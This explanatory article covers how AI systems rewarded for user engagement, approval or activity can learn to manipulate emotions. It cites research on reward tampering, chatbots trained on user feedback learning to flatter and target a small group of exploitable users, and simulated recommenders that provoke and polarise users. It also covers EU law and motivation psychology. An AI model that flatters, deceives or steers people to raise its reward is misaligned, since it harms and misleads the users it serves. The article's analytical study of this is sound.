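# How AI Systems Rewarded for Human Productivity or Engagement Can Learn to Manipulate Emotions

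## Training a system on what people do

A program texts a person once every morning and receives a score the next day for how much that person walked. Over some months, it learns which messages tend to come before long walks and sends those more often.

Programs of this kind use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing the results. Those results can be almost anything people do, such as walking, working, pressing a thumbs-up or staying for another video. Emotions affect all of these behaviours. Praise, guilt, flattery, criticism or a comparison with the neighbours can change how far someone walks or how long they stay, so a system rewarded for increasing such behaviour might learn to use them. Whether such systems learn this, and under what conditions, is an open question in AI safety.

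### How the learning works

The walking program is a real one that Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues built for people with type 2 diabetes and described in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (2017). Its parts illustrate three basic terms. The *situation* is the information the system has when it decides, which here was the patient's age and gender, recent activity, progress towards a weekly goal, and the number of days since each kind of message was last sent. The *action* is the system's choice, here among four options: a reminder that the patient needed to exercise, praise for keeping to the plan, praise for doing better than other people, or no message. The *reward signal* is the number that developers train the system to make as large as possible, here the patient's minutes of activity on one day divided by the minutes on the day before.

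The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation, and the system learns it from data. In the walking program, a statistical model predicted the reward that each of the four options would bring for a given patient that day, and the program refitted the model daily on all the data so far. If the program always sent the option with the best prediction, it would learn nothing about the others, and an early mistake might never be corrected. It therefore has to send an option that looks worse some of the time, which is called *exploration*. Yom-Tov and colleagues gave each option a more than 10% chance of being sent. Exploration is uncomfortable when the environment is a person, because the system can only find out what a harsh message does by sending one.

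The walking program was close to a *contextual bandit*, a method that chooses each action based on the current situation and learns from the immediate result. Its *planning horizon*, how far ahead the training counts the consequences of an action, was about a day. A longer horizon changes what a system can learn. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender (a system that picks the next post or video) cannot addict anyone in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually.

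### Proxies and feedback

A computer cannot directly measure health, satisfaction or good work, so developers use a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*. The doctors in the diabetes study wanted better control of blood sugar, but the reward counted walking. The phone recorded only unbroken walks of ten minutes or more, so a patient who took six nine-minute walks would have scored nothing.

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the proxy is a person's behaviour, it can fail because the system can raise the measure by changing the person. Researchers call it *feedback tampering* when a system influences users to get better ratings from them without serving them any better.

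With chatbots, the proxy is often itself a model. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators judge a chatbot's responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The predictions then serve as the reward signal, so humans don't have to judge every response. The chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is high for bad reasons. As a possible example, Carroll and colleagues note that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because a confident tone persuaded annotators who could not check the answer.

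Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe a growing interest in training on ordinary users' ratings as well. Those ratings cost the company nothing and fit its commercial interest in keeping customers happy. But users can misjudge a chatbot. Some like to hear that they are right, many rate a conversation before its consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the chatbot did in the background. An *exploitable user* is someone a system can get to give positive feedback in ways that harm or deceive them. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable".

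Yom-Tov and colleagues use "feedback" to mean the messages that the program sends to the patient, while Williams and colleagues use it to mean the ratings that the user sends to the chatbot. To keep these separate, *performance feedback* here means what the system tells a person about how they are doing, such as praise, criticism or a comparison, and *user feedback* means what a person tells the system through a rating, a reaction or continued use. A learning system can join the two in a loop, in which it sends performance feedback, the person responds, and the response shapes the next message.

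### Three rewards

Systems that learn from people mostly get their reward from one of three sources. The first is a person's output or activity, such as minutes walked, parcels packed or exercises finished. The second is approval, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a star rating. The third is time spent, including return visits, which matters most for social feeds and companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner).

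The developer's choice of reward affects which tactics the system favours. If the reward is approval, a message that annoys the user lowers the score at once, so flattery is safer than criticism. If the reward is output, annoying users doesn't lower the score as long as they keep walking or packing. If the reward is time spent, even a quarrel can score well, provided the user keeps typing.

### What counts as manipulation

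An AI system can influence people in useful ways. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. *Manipulation* is a kind of influence that works by exploiting a weakness in feeling or judgement, in a way the person does not see or would reject if they did. Philosophers disagree about the details, and rather than try to settle them, Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria on which the competing definitions depend.

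A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. A causal diagram can make this exact by showing the paths from the system's action to its reward. If a path runs through the person's mood, the system has an incentive to influence that mood. It may still never do so, for instance because it has too little data to learn that this works.

The term *intent* distinguishes systems that reliably act on such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about minds. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one promising check is to change what an action achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, one could test whether the program stops sending guilt-inducing messages when they no longer lead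 people to walk.

*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm*, on one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, means the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action. Applying this definition requires guessing what would have happened otherwise and making a value judgement about which changes in a person are bad.

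Suppose now that a walking program can send any of three messages:

- "You planned three walks this week and have taken one." This is true.
- "Nine of the ten people in your group walked more than you." This is also true, and the policy picked it because people like this recipient walk further after reading it.
- "You are exercising more than the average person in your group." The recipient has no group.

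The incentive is the same for all three, since each earns the reward by affecting the recipient's state of mind. If a learned policy chose them for their predicted effect, all three also meet at least a modest standard of intent, so they have to be distinguished by how covert and how harmful they are.

The reminder passes easily. People know what reminders are for, and a recipient who learned exactly how the program chose it would probably shrug.

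The stinging comparison is the hard case because every word is true and the recipient can see that somebody wants her to move. She cannot see that the program chose it over other true sentences because of its effect on people like her. True statements can still manipulate. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who wants to keep someone off a plane and does it by telling them about real, recent crashes. The comparison makes her walk more but think less of herself, and the reward signal does not weigh that benefit against the harm. It seems fair to call the message manipulative if it works because it stings and she would object on learning how the program chose it. However, the program predicts minutes of walking and has no representation of a sting, so "because it stings" is an outsider's explanation of why the prediction was high.

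The false comparison is clearly covert, because it works only if the recipient doesn't know that the group is imaginary. Carroll and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. Yom-Tov and colleagues actually sent this message to patients they had never divided into groups, and wrote that their messages "did not necessarily reflect reality". Yet if the patient's blood sugar falls, it is hard to identify any harm, so a definition of manipulation that required harm might not cover the message.

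*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They call influence that a person notices persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. Guilt fits this scheme badly. Someone can recognise a guilt trip, resent it and give in anyway without being coerced in the usual sense, because all her options are still open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires, and this seems the better view of emotional pressure.

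### The definition in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids marketing or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

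The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" broadly, so the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, this can happen when the training data contain many instances of manipulation or when the system games human feedback. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines also include techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the ban can apply to guilt trips.

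Most everyday cases don't cause enough harm to break the law. The Commission gives an example close to the walking program, in which a well-being chatbot leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water, possibly causing a heart attack. That chatbot breaks the law even if its provider meant well. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not serious enough. A single hurtful comparison surely isn't either, but the Commission notes that psychological harm can accumulate, so a year of such comparisons might be.

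Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that learned from output figures alone which employees respond to criticism would probably fall outside the ban, since it would not use biometric data or identify emotions.

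Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and still apply in late 2026. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but about a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to add bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Those bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording on manipulation and emotion inference. The guidelines are not binding. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited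 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission reserved authoritative interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice, so the court could still reject the broad reading of "purposefully".

### Where emotional pressure comes from

Manipulative messages can come from sources other than reward training. Designers have long built pressure into products by hand, as with subscriptions that take one click to start and hours to cancel. Language models first train on a huge body of human writing, including novels, in which people often flatter and shame one another. A model can reproduce this behavior when suitably prompted, even before any reward training, and developers struggle to filter it out because so much of it is subtle. A system can also learn to pressure people because doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers viewers into a long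 video series because people who have spent hours on it feel they must finish.

These origins leave different evidence. Pressure learned from a reward should grow as training goes on and change if developers change the reward. Copied pressure is present when training starts. Designed pressure appears in a template, instruction or screen layout that somebody wrote.

In practice, the sources of manipulation mix. Yom-Tov and colleagues wrote the false comparison themselves, and their algorithm learned only when to send it and to whom. A chatbot may copy a guilt-inducing phrase from human text, then use it more often because users respond to it. Carroll and colleagues add a case without reinforcement learning, in which engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust a system, keep the versions that do best on the company's metrics, and so drift towards long-term manipulation that nobody chose. They expected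 training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Testing this forecast requires knowing how a system behaved before and after its reward training, which a screenshot of an app's guilt-inducing message can't show.

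## Why such a reward can favour emotional pressure

A system rewarded for what people do can raise its reward by being useful to them or by changing their moods, beliefs and preferences. The reward signal does not distinguish between the two, so training favours whichever produces more reward.

### The person as part of the environment

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action brings a reward and affects the next state of the environment. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. The standard version assumes that the rule for turning events into reward never changes. That assumption fails when the reward is a person's reaction, because people react differently to the same message depending on their mood.

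Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the person into the problem. They add a variable, θ, for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If s is the rest of the environment and a is the action, the total reward over H steps is, slightly simplified:

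R(s₁, θ₁, a₁) + R(s₂, θ₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, θ_H, a_H)

The action a₁ affects this sum through the first term, where the person reacts to it in their present state, and through θ₂, the state in which they will react to whatever comes next. A policy that maximises the sum will choose an action that gets a worse reaction today if it leaves the person in a state that produces better reactions later. Nobody has to program this in, because the system earns reward by learning how its environment responds, and the person is part of that environment.

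When the reward counts clicks or steps, the counting rule stays fixed, and the person's hidden state affects what happens next rather than how the reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) model news feeds this way in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The incentive is the same, but they argue that most remedies for tampering with a reward function do not work here.

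*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a system can have an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to reward. The test requires only a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through the variable to the reward. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses which posts to show and is rewarded for clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the user's clicks, another from the posts to the user's opinions after reading them, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The recommender can therefore have an incentive to influence the user's later opinions. It can't have one over the user's original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

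Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The test covers systems that make a single decision, including contextual bandits, so the diabetes program could have such an incentive even though it plans only one day ahead.

A diagram can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and whoever draws it must already know what causes what. It also leaves out side effects. Suppose a critical message lowers a patient's self-esteem, and self-esteem has no influence on walking. The system then has no incentive to hurt the patient but may still do so every morning. The remedies proposed by Everitt and colleagues and in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aim to keep such causal chains out of training,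 so they would not prevent this kind of harm.

### A small minority of exploitable users

The incentive can exist even when almost everyone prefers honesty. Suppose a chatbot can give honest advice or flatter, and its reward is the share of users who approve. Most users (98%) approve of honest advice with probability 0.70 and of flattery with probability 0.50. The other 2% are exploitable, and approve of honest advice with probability 0.40 and of flattery with probability 0.90.

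| Policy | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.694 |
| Flattery for everyone | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.508 |
| Flattery for the 2% only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

The last figure, for example, is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90. The highest score comes from flattering only the 2%. A developer who compared only honesty for everyone with flattery for everyone would miss this and conclude that honesty scores much higher. Making the minority smaller would not change the best policy, because that policy picks the best action separately for each kind of user the system can tell apart. The size of the group only affects how much the system gains, which here is one percentage point.

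The system can learn to flatter users without being sure which ones are exploitable. Suppose that a proportion q of users who mention being lonely are exploitable. Flattering the group earns an average reward of 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), and honesty earns 0.4q + 0.7(1 − q), so flattery earns more once q exceeds about 29%. The system could then flatter the whole group even if most people in it would have preferred honest advice.

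A developer would also find this gain hard to notice. Distinguishing an average rating of 0.704 from one of 0.694 at two standard errors takes roughly 17,000 ratings of each version. Among exploitable users alone, about a dozen ratings of each kind of reply are enough to detect the gap between 0.90 and 0.40. A system that picks up on a cue identifying these users could therefore learn the tactic long before the average visibly changed. When Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users, 2% of whom were exploitable, the models learned to target that minority.

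### How far ahead the system looks

Flattery requires no planning because the approval comes at once. Other tactics lower the reward at first and raise it later. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns the system −100 but turns him into a believer, after which each further conspiracy theory earns +100. The total reward is negative after one step, zero after two and positive from the third, so converting him is optimal over any horizon longer than two steps. They also prove a more general result for a simplified case with two possible cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the average long-run reward after the user's state changes is higher than the best available without the change, causing the change becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

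A short horizon is not always safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings a click now but erodes the user's trust later. A system that counts only the next click will always choose it, while a system with a longer horizon would not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. For emotional pressure, the effect of the horizon may depend on the kind of pressure. A guilt trip that gets someone out walking today but makes them delete the app next month raises the reward only over a short horizon, whereas slowly making someone dependent on the app's praise raises it only over a long one.

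A system can also end up optimising over a longer horizon than its developers chose. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change the data they will later receive, for instance by changing their users. They call an incentive *hidden* if the behaviour it encourages would improve performance but the learning algorithm would not learn that behaviour, even with ample capacity and training. They tested algorithms on a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating now, but lowers the next turn's reward by a whole point. A learner trained only on immediate reward should defect, and the plain algorithms did.

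The researchers then added population-based training, an automatic tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though they were still trained only on their immediate rewards. Learners that had sacrificed points earlier were doing better when the tuning method compared them, so it copied them. Even without this tuning, another algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly cooperated in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so the points earned by its earlier cooperation raised its estimate of the value of cooperating now.

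### Whose approval should count

In another example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

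When an AI system can change what a person wants, its training objective has to settle which version of the person's preferences counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find flaws in all of them. Recommenders trained on engagement roughly use the person's preferences at each moment, which can favour changing those preferences. Using only the final preferences is worse, because it ignores every objection the person had along the way. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this option, since annotators judge a response after it may have influenced them. The model may then learn to persuade them by flattery or by leaving things out.

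Scoring a system by the person's initial state can still reward harmful behaviour, even though the system seems to gain nothing from changing that state. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might go on encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns that he endorsed at the start. This scoring can even favour changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

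The remaining options are no better. Using the preferences a person would have developed without the system means giving up on helping them improve on those preferences, and can still favour unwanted influence. Forbidding the system to change how those preferences develop often leaves it unable to do anything. Counting only the immediate reward brings back clickbait, and choosing one set of preferences requires somebody to decide which set is correct. The most cautious option allows only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing, but for Bob the only such policy is to do nothing.

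These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But better measurement alone would not solve the problem, since it arises in their analysis even when the designer knows exactly what the person would want in every state. A patient who resented guilt-inducing messages in March may be fitter and grateful for them in June. Her gratitude could be sincere and still be a product of the messages. A reward based on such gratitude would favour any pressure that people come to be grateful for.

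### What simulated recommenders learned

Several groups have tested whether learning algorithms act on these incentives, using simulated users whose preferences the researchers could read directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that the recommender's content made convenient. Some preferences made their choices more predictable, which allowed higher engagement. A recommender trained over a long horizon achieved total engagement of 7.49 per user, compared with 5.71 for one that optimised only one step ahead. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original preferences, the long-horizon system fell to −0.08 and the one-step system to 1.99, so the system with the higher engagement was showing users things they would originally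 have found worthless. The researchers say that they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ.

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans shows the tactic in more detail. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and was rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. This rule greatly simplified findings about real social media users.

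A Q-learning algorithm trained on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left to strongly right, settled on a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out which side the user was on. During the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. For the rest of the session, it showed articles from the user's own side. The centrist, whom it could not polarise, got suitable recommendations. The simulated users had no emotions, but using opposing articles this way on real people would be called provocation.

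A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one performed about as well. The comparison is imperfect, since random recommendations also polarise some users by accident, but it suggests that deliberate provocation gained the system rather little.

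Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so some drift in users' interests and in the mix of users was certain. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up both kinds of drift. Among equally accurate learners, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, it caused less. A test on a weak system could therefore miss a tactic that a stronger system would find.

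In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. The results show that ordinary learning algorithms can find and use such rules, but not how easily real people change.

### Steering real people in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested trained systems on real people. Reinforcement learning requires far more practice than volunteers can provide, so the researchers recorded people playing simple games under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this artificial player, rewarding the adversary whenever the player behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

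In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice paid off. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make players prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 payoffs to each. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, where equal payoffs might suggest 50%. The adversary had learned to assign that square's payoffs to turns when players were likely to choose it, and the other square's payoffs to turns when they were unlikely to. Players therefore got a misleading picture of the two squares, even though every smiley face was truthful.

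In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and had no information about the player's responses. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game comes closest to emotional manipulation. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. When rewarded for its own earnings, the adversary repaid generously early on, cut repayments sharply once players had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. When the researchers instead rewarded it for equalising the two sides' earnings, the same method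 narrowed the gap between them.

Players earned only 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face or unit of money. The researchers did not measure how the players felt, and they compared the 70% result with an assumed even split rather than a control group. The adversaries also depended on a good model of their target. One trained against a textbook learning algorithm reached only 58.1% against the artificial human player. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since used smaller, more interpretable networks to study how such reward schedules steer people.

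A fitness program rewarded for minutes walked, like the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built to steer people, has a target behaviour and learns which inputs produce it. The makers of a fitness app only want to help, but their intent makes little difference to how the algorithm learns.

### From incentive to behaviour

Even a strong incentive may never lead to manipulation, because the system also needs actions that can express the tactic. The diabetes program had four options, and none was a guilt trip, so training could not have produced one. A chatbot can write almost any sentence, so its available actions hardly limit the tactics it could learn.

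The system also has to try the tactic by chance, because training can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred. A well-behaved chatbot might never try harmful flattery, or might try it too rarely for training to reinforce it. This protection may be weak, however. The models that Williams and colleagues trained were almost entirely well behaved at first, but random variation in their responses was enough for them to find the tactic.

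Finally, the gain has to be large enough to affect training. How much a person walks varies with the weather, their work and their health, and this variation can easily hide the small effect of one message on one mood. Being useful may also earn more reward than emotional pressure. Krueger and colleagues note that a system may not act on an incentive because the tactic is too hard to learn or because other ways of improving its score are more rewarding.

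All of this assumes that emotional pressure works. If criticism makes people walk less or work worse, a system rewarded for their output has an incentive to avoid it, at least when the decline occurs within its planning horizon.

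## When controlling feedback raises or lowers effort

In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci published an early experiment on how outside pressure affects people's wish to do a task. Students spent an hour on each of three days assembling the pieces of a puzzle cube to match drawings. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left them alone for eight minutes to continue the puzzle or read magazines. On the second day only, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle they completed, while the other group was never paid. Fang, Gerhart and Ledford (2013) recount in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* that the paid students spent more of their free time on the puzzle than the unpaid students on the second day, but less on the third, when the payments had stopped.

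Deci used the free minutes to measure *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do a task for its own sake, and concluded that the money had reduced it. When an outside reward, rule or form of control causes such a loss, it is called *crowding out*. A learning system rewarded for puzzle time on the second day would have learned to pay the students.

### How the same praise can inform or control

Deci and Richard Ryan developed *cognitive evaluation theory* to explain results like these. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) describe it in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. According to the theory, people have psychological needs for autonomy (the sense that their actions are their own) and competence (the sense that they are good at something). Their intrinsic motivation rises when events satisfy these needs and falls when events frustrate them.

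A reward or a comment can affect a person's needs for autonomy and competence at once. If she takes it as an attempt to steer her, she starts to see the cause of her behaviour as outside herself, and her motivation falls. If she takes it as news that she is doing well, she feels more competent and her motivation rises. People take most praise partly each way, so the net effect depends on which interpretation is stronger. Tone and setting influence this. For example, a demanding manager can make a compliment feel like an order.

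Performance feedback is *controlling* when the recipient experiences it as pressure to behave in a set way, and *informational* when they experience it as information about their competence, without pressure. The same sentence can therefore be controlling for one person and informational for another.

Ryan (1982) compared informational and controlling feedback in *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere*. He had 128 undergraduates search for hidden figures in three puzzles. Half received informational feedback, which gave their scores and told them they had done considerably better than average. The other half received controlling feedback, such as "Excellent, you should keep up the good work". Ryan then left each student alone with more puzzles and some magazines, and observed whether they kept doing the puzzles. Students who had received controlling feedback showed less intrinsic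 motivation. This was true whether the experimenter gave the feedback or the students gave it to themselves, so the pressure did not have to come from another person.

Other experiments used equally small changes of wording. In one, the experimenter gave some participants informational praise, telling them they were doing really well compared with most people. Others received controlling praise: they were told that most of the data so far had been unusable, but that theirs would be usable if they kept it up. Deci and colleagues combined four studies that compared the two kinds of praise, using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Motivation was 0.78 lower after controlling praise than after informational praise. If motivation follows a bell curve, a random person given informational praise would be more motivated than a random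 person given controlling praise about 71% of the time.

Three of the four studies also had a group that received no feedback. Compared with that group, informational praise raised motivation by 0.66 and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. This decrease is the best evidence that praise can be worse for motivation than no feedback, but it comes from only three experiments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.82.

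Whether feedback informs or controls has little to do with whether it is honest. The diabetes program's false message that patients were exercising more than their group's average closely resembles the informational praise in these experiments. Cognitive evaluation theory implies that the message should have raised patients' motivation if they believed it. A true message that most of the group had walked further could lower a patient's motivation even if she felt no pressure, because it is bad news about her competence. A system that avoided controlling feedback could therefore still manipulate people by flattering them.

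### Rewards, praise and the size of the effects

Deci and colleagues analysed 128 experiments using two measures of intrinsic motivation: how long people continued the task in a free period and how interesting they said it was. A negative figure means the reward left people less motivated than a group that received no reward.

| What people received | Effect on free choice | Effect on reported interest |
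|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The theory explains the order of the first three. A reward for good work gives people information about their competence that can offset the control, while a reward for taking part does not. But a reward for good work can also indicate that someone fell short. In seven studies, people received less than the maximum on offer, and their free-choice motivation fell by 0.80, the worst result for any kind of reward. Deci and colleagues point out that workplaces commonly use rewards that rise and fall with performance. The unrewarded group in these seven studies received no feedback, so the figure combines the effect of the reward with that of the disappointing feedback.

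The averages have two exceptions. Praise raised free-choice motivation by 0.43 among college students but only by a non-significant 0.11 among children, which the theory had not predicted. And in 11 experiments that compared interesting tasks with dull ones, tangible rewards such as money or prizes lowered free-choice motivation by 0.68 for the interesting tasks but had no significant effect for the dull ones, where people had little motivation to lose.

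It is also uncertain how well these measures capture intrinsic motivation. Across 17 studies, the correlation between how long people continued an activity and how interested they said they were averaged only 0.35. Ryan, Koestner and Deci argue in *Ego-involved persistence* that people sometimes continue when they are free to stop because they put pressure on themselves. Someone who keeps walking out of guilt would look intrinsically motivated to a researcher who measures only how long they walk, and to a program that counts steps.

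### The dispute over crowding out

The psychologists Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger have long argued that crowding out is rarer than Deci and Ryan suppose. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Cameron and Pierce found that rewards had no overall effect on free-choice behaviour and that tangible rewards reduced it by only 0.21. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), Cameron and Pierce concluded that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems in the classroom and proposed abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Eisenberger and Cameron later called the undermining effect largely a myth and attributed the cases where it does occur to learned helplessness. In their account, people stop trying when they learn that they cannot control a reward because it does not depend on how well they work, but effort itself becomes rewarding when the reward depends on quality.

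Deci and colleagues replied that their critics had averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, left out relevant studies and included some without proper control groups. When they added dull tasks to their own analysis, the overall loss only fell from 0.24 to 0.21, so they conceded that this choice explained relatively little of the disagreement. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered with *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

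The critics propose general interest theory, which holds that a reward's effect depends on what it symbolises. A bonus for good work can signal that the task is important and the worker capable, so it should raise intrinsic motivation, and precise standards should help rather than feel oppressive. Fang and colleagues support this with a study two of them did of office workers at eight Taiwanese companies. Workers whose pay depended more on their individual performance were more interested in their work, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.38. But the study also found that people who felt in control of their own fate, and people who cared about outside rewards, tended to join companies with such pay. This self-selection makes it hard for a survey to establish whether the pay raised workers' interest. It also suggests that experiments that assign people to rewards at random may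 overstate the loss of intrinsic motivation in ordinary jobs, where people who dislike a pay scheme can work elsewhere.

The dispute mainly concerns money and prizes, so it matters less for AI systems that send messages. Both camps found that praise raises free-choice motivation, with Cameron and Pierce reporting an effect size of 0.38 and Deci and colleagues reporting 0.33. The claim that controlling praise backfires is less well supported, because so few experiments have tested it.

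### Criticism and emotional language

If criticism damages people's sense of competence, it should reduce their intrinsic motivation. Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, which covers 78 studies. People who received criticism were less motivated than people who received praise (effect size −0.36), but not significantly less than people who received neutral feedback or none (−0.06). The experimenters gave criticism regardless of how well people had done, so these results reflect the effect of hearing criticism rather than of failing.

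An average near zero can hide effects in both directions, and the individual results varied widely. The effect of criticism seemed to depend on how it was delivered. Compared with neutral or no feedback, criticism given in person had no effect on motivation (+0.01), while criticism delivered by other means lowered it by 0.49. This suggests that criticism from an app may lower motivation, but the second figure comes from only eight comparisons, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared criticism with praise. They also distinguished feedback only by how it was delivered, not by whether a human or an algorithm had judged the work.

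Criticism that explained how to improve, or that came with some praise, appeared to raise motivation in an analysis that assumed a single true effect across all studies. In an analysis that let the effect vary between studies, which seems more realistic given how much the results differed, both benefits shrank to almost nothing. The same happened to the apparent advantage of measuring people against a fixed standard instead of against one another. In five comparisons, criticism phrased to respect people's autonomy lowered motivation by 0.43, a worse result than cognitive evaluation theory would predict, although the effect was not statistically significant.

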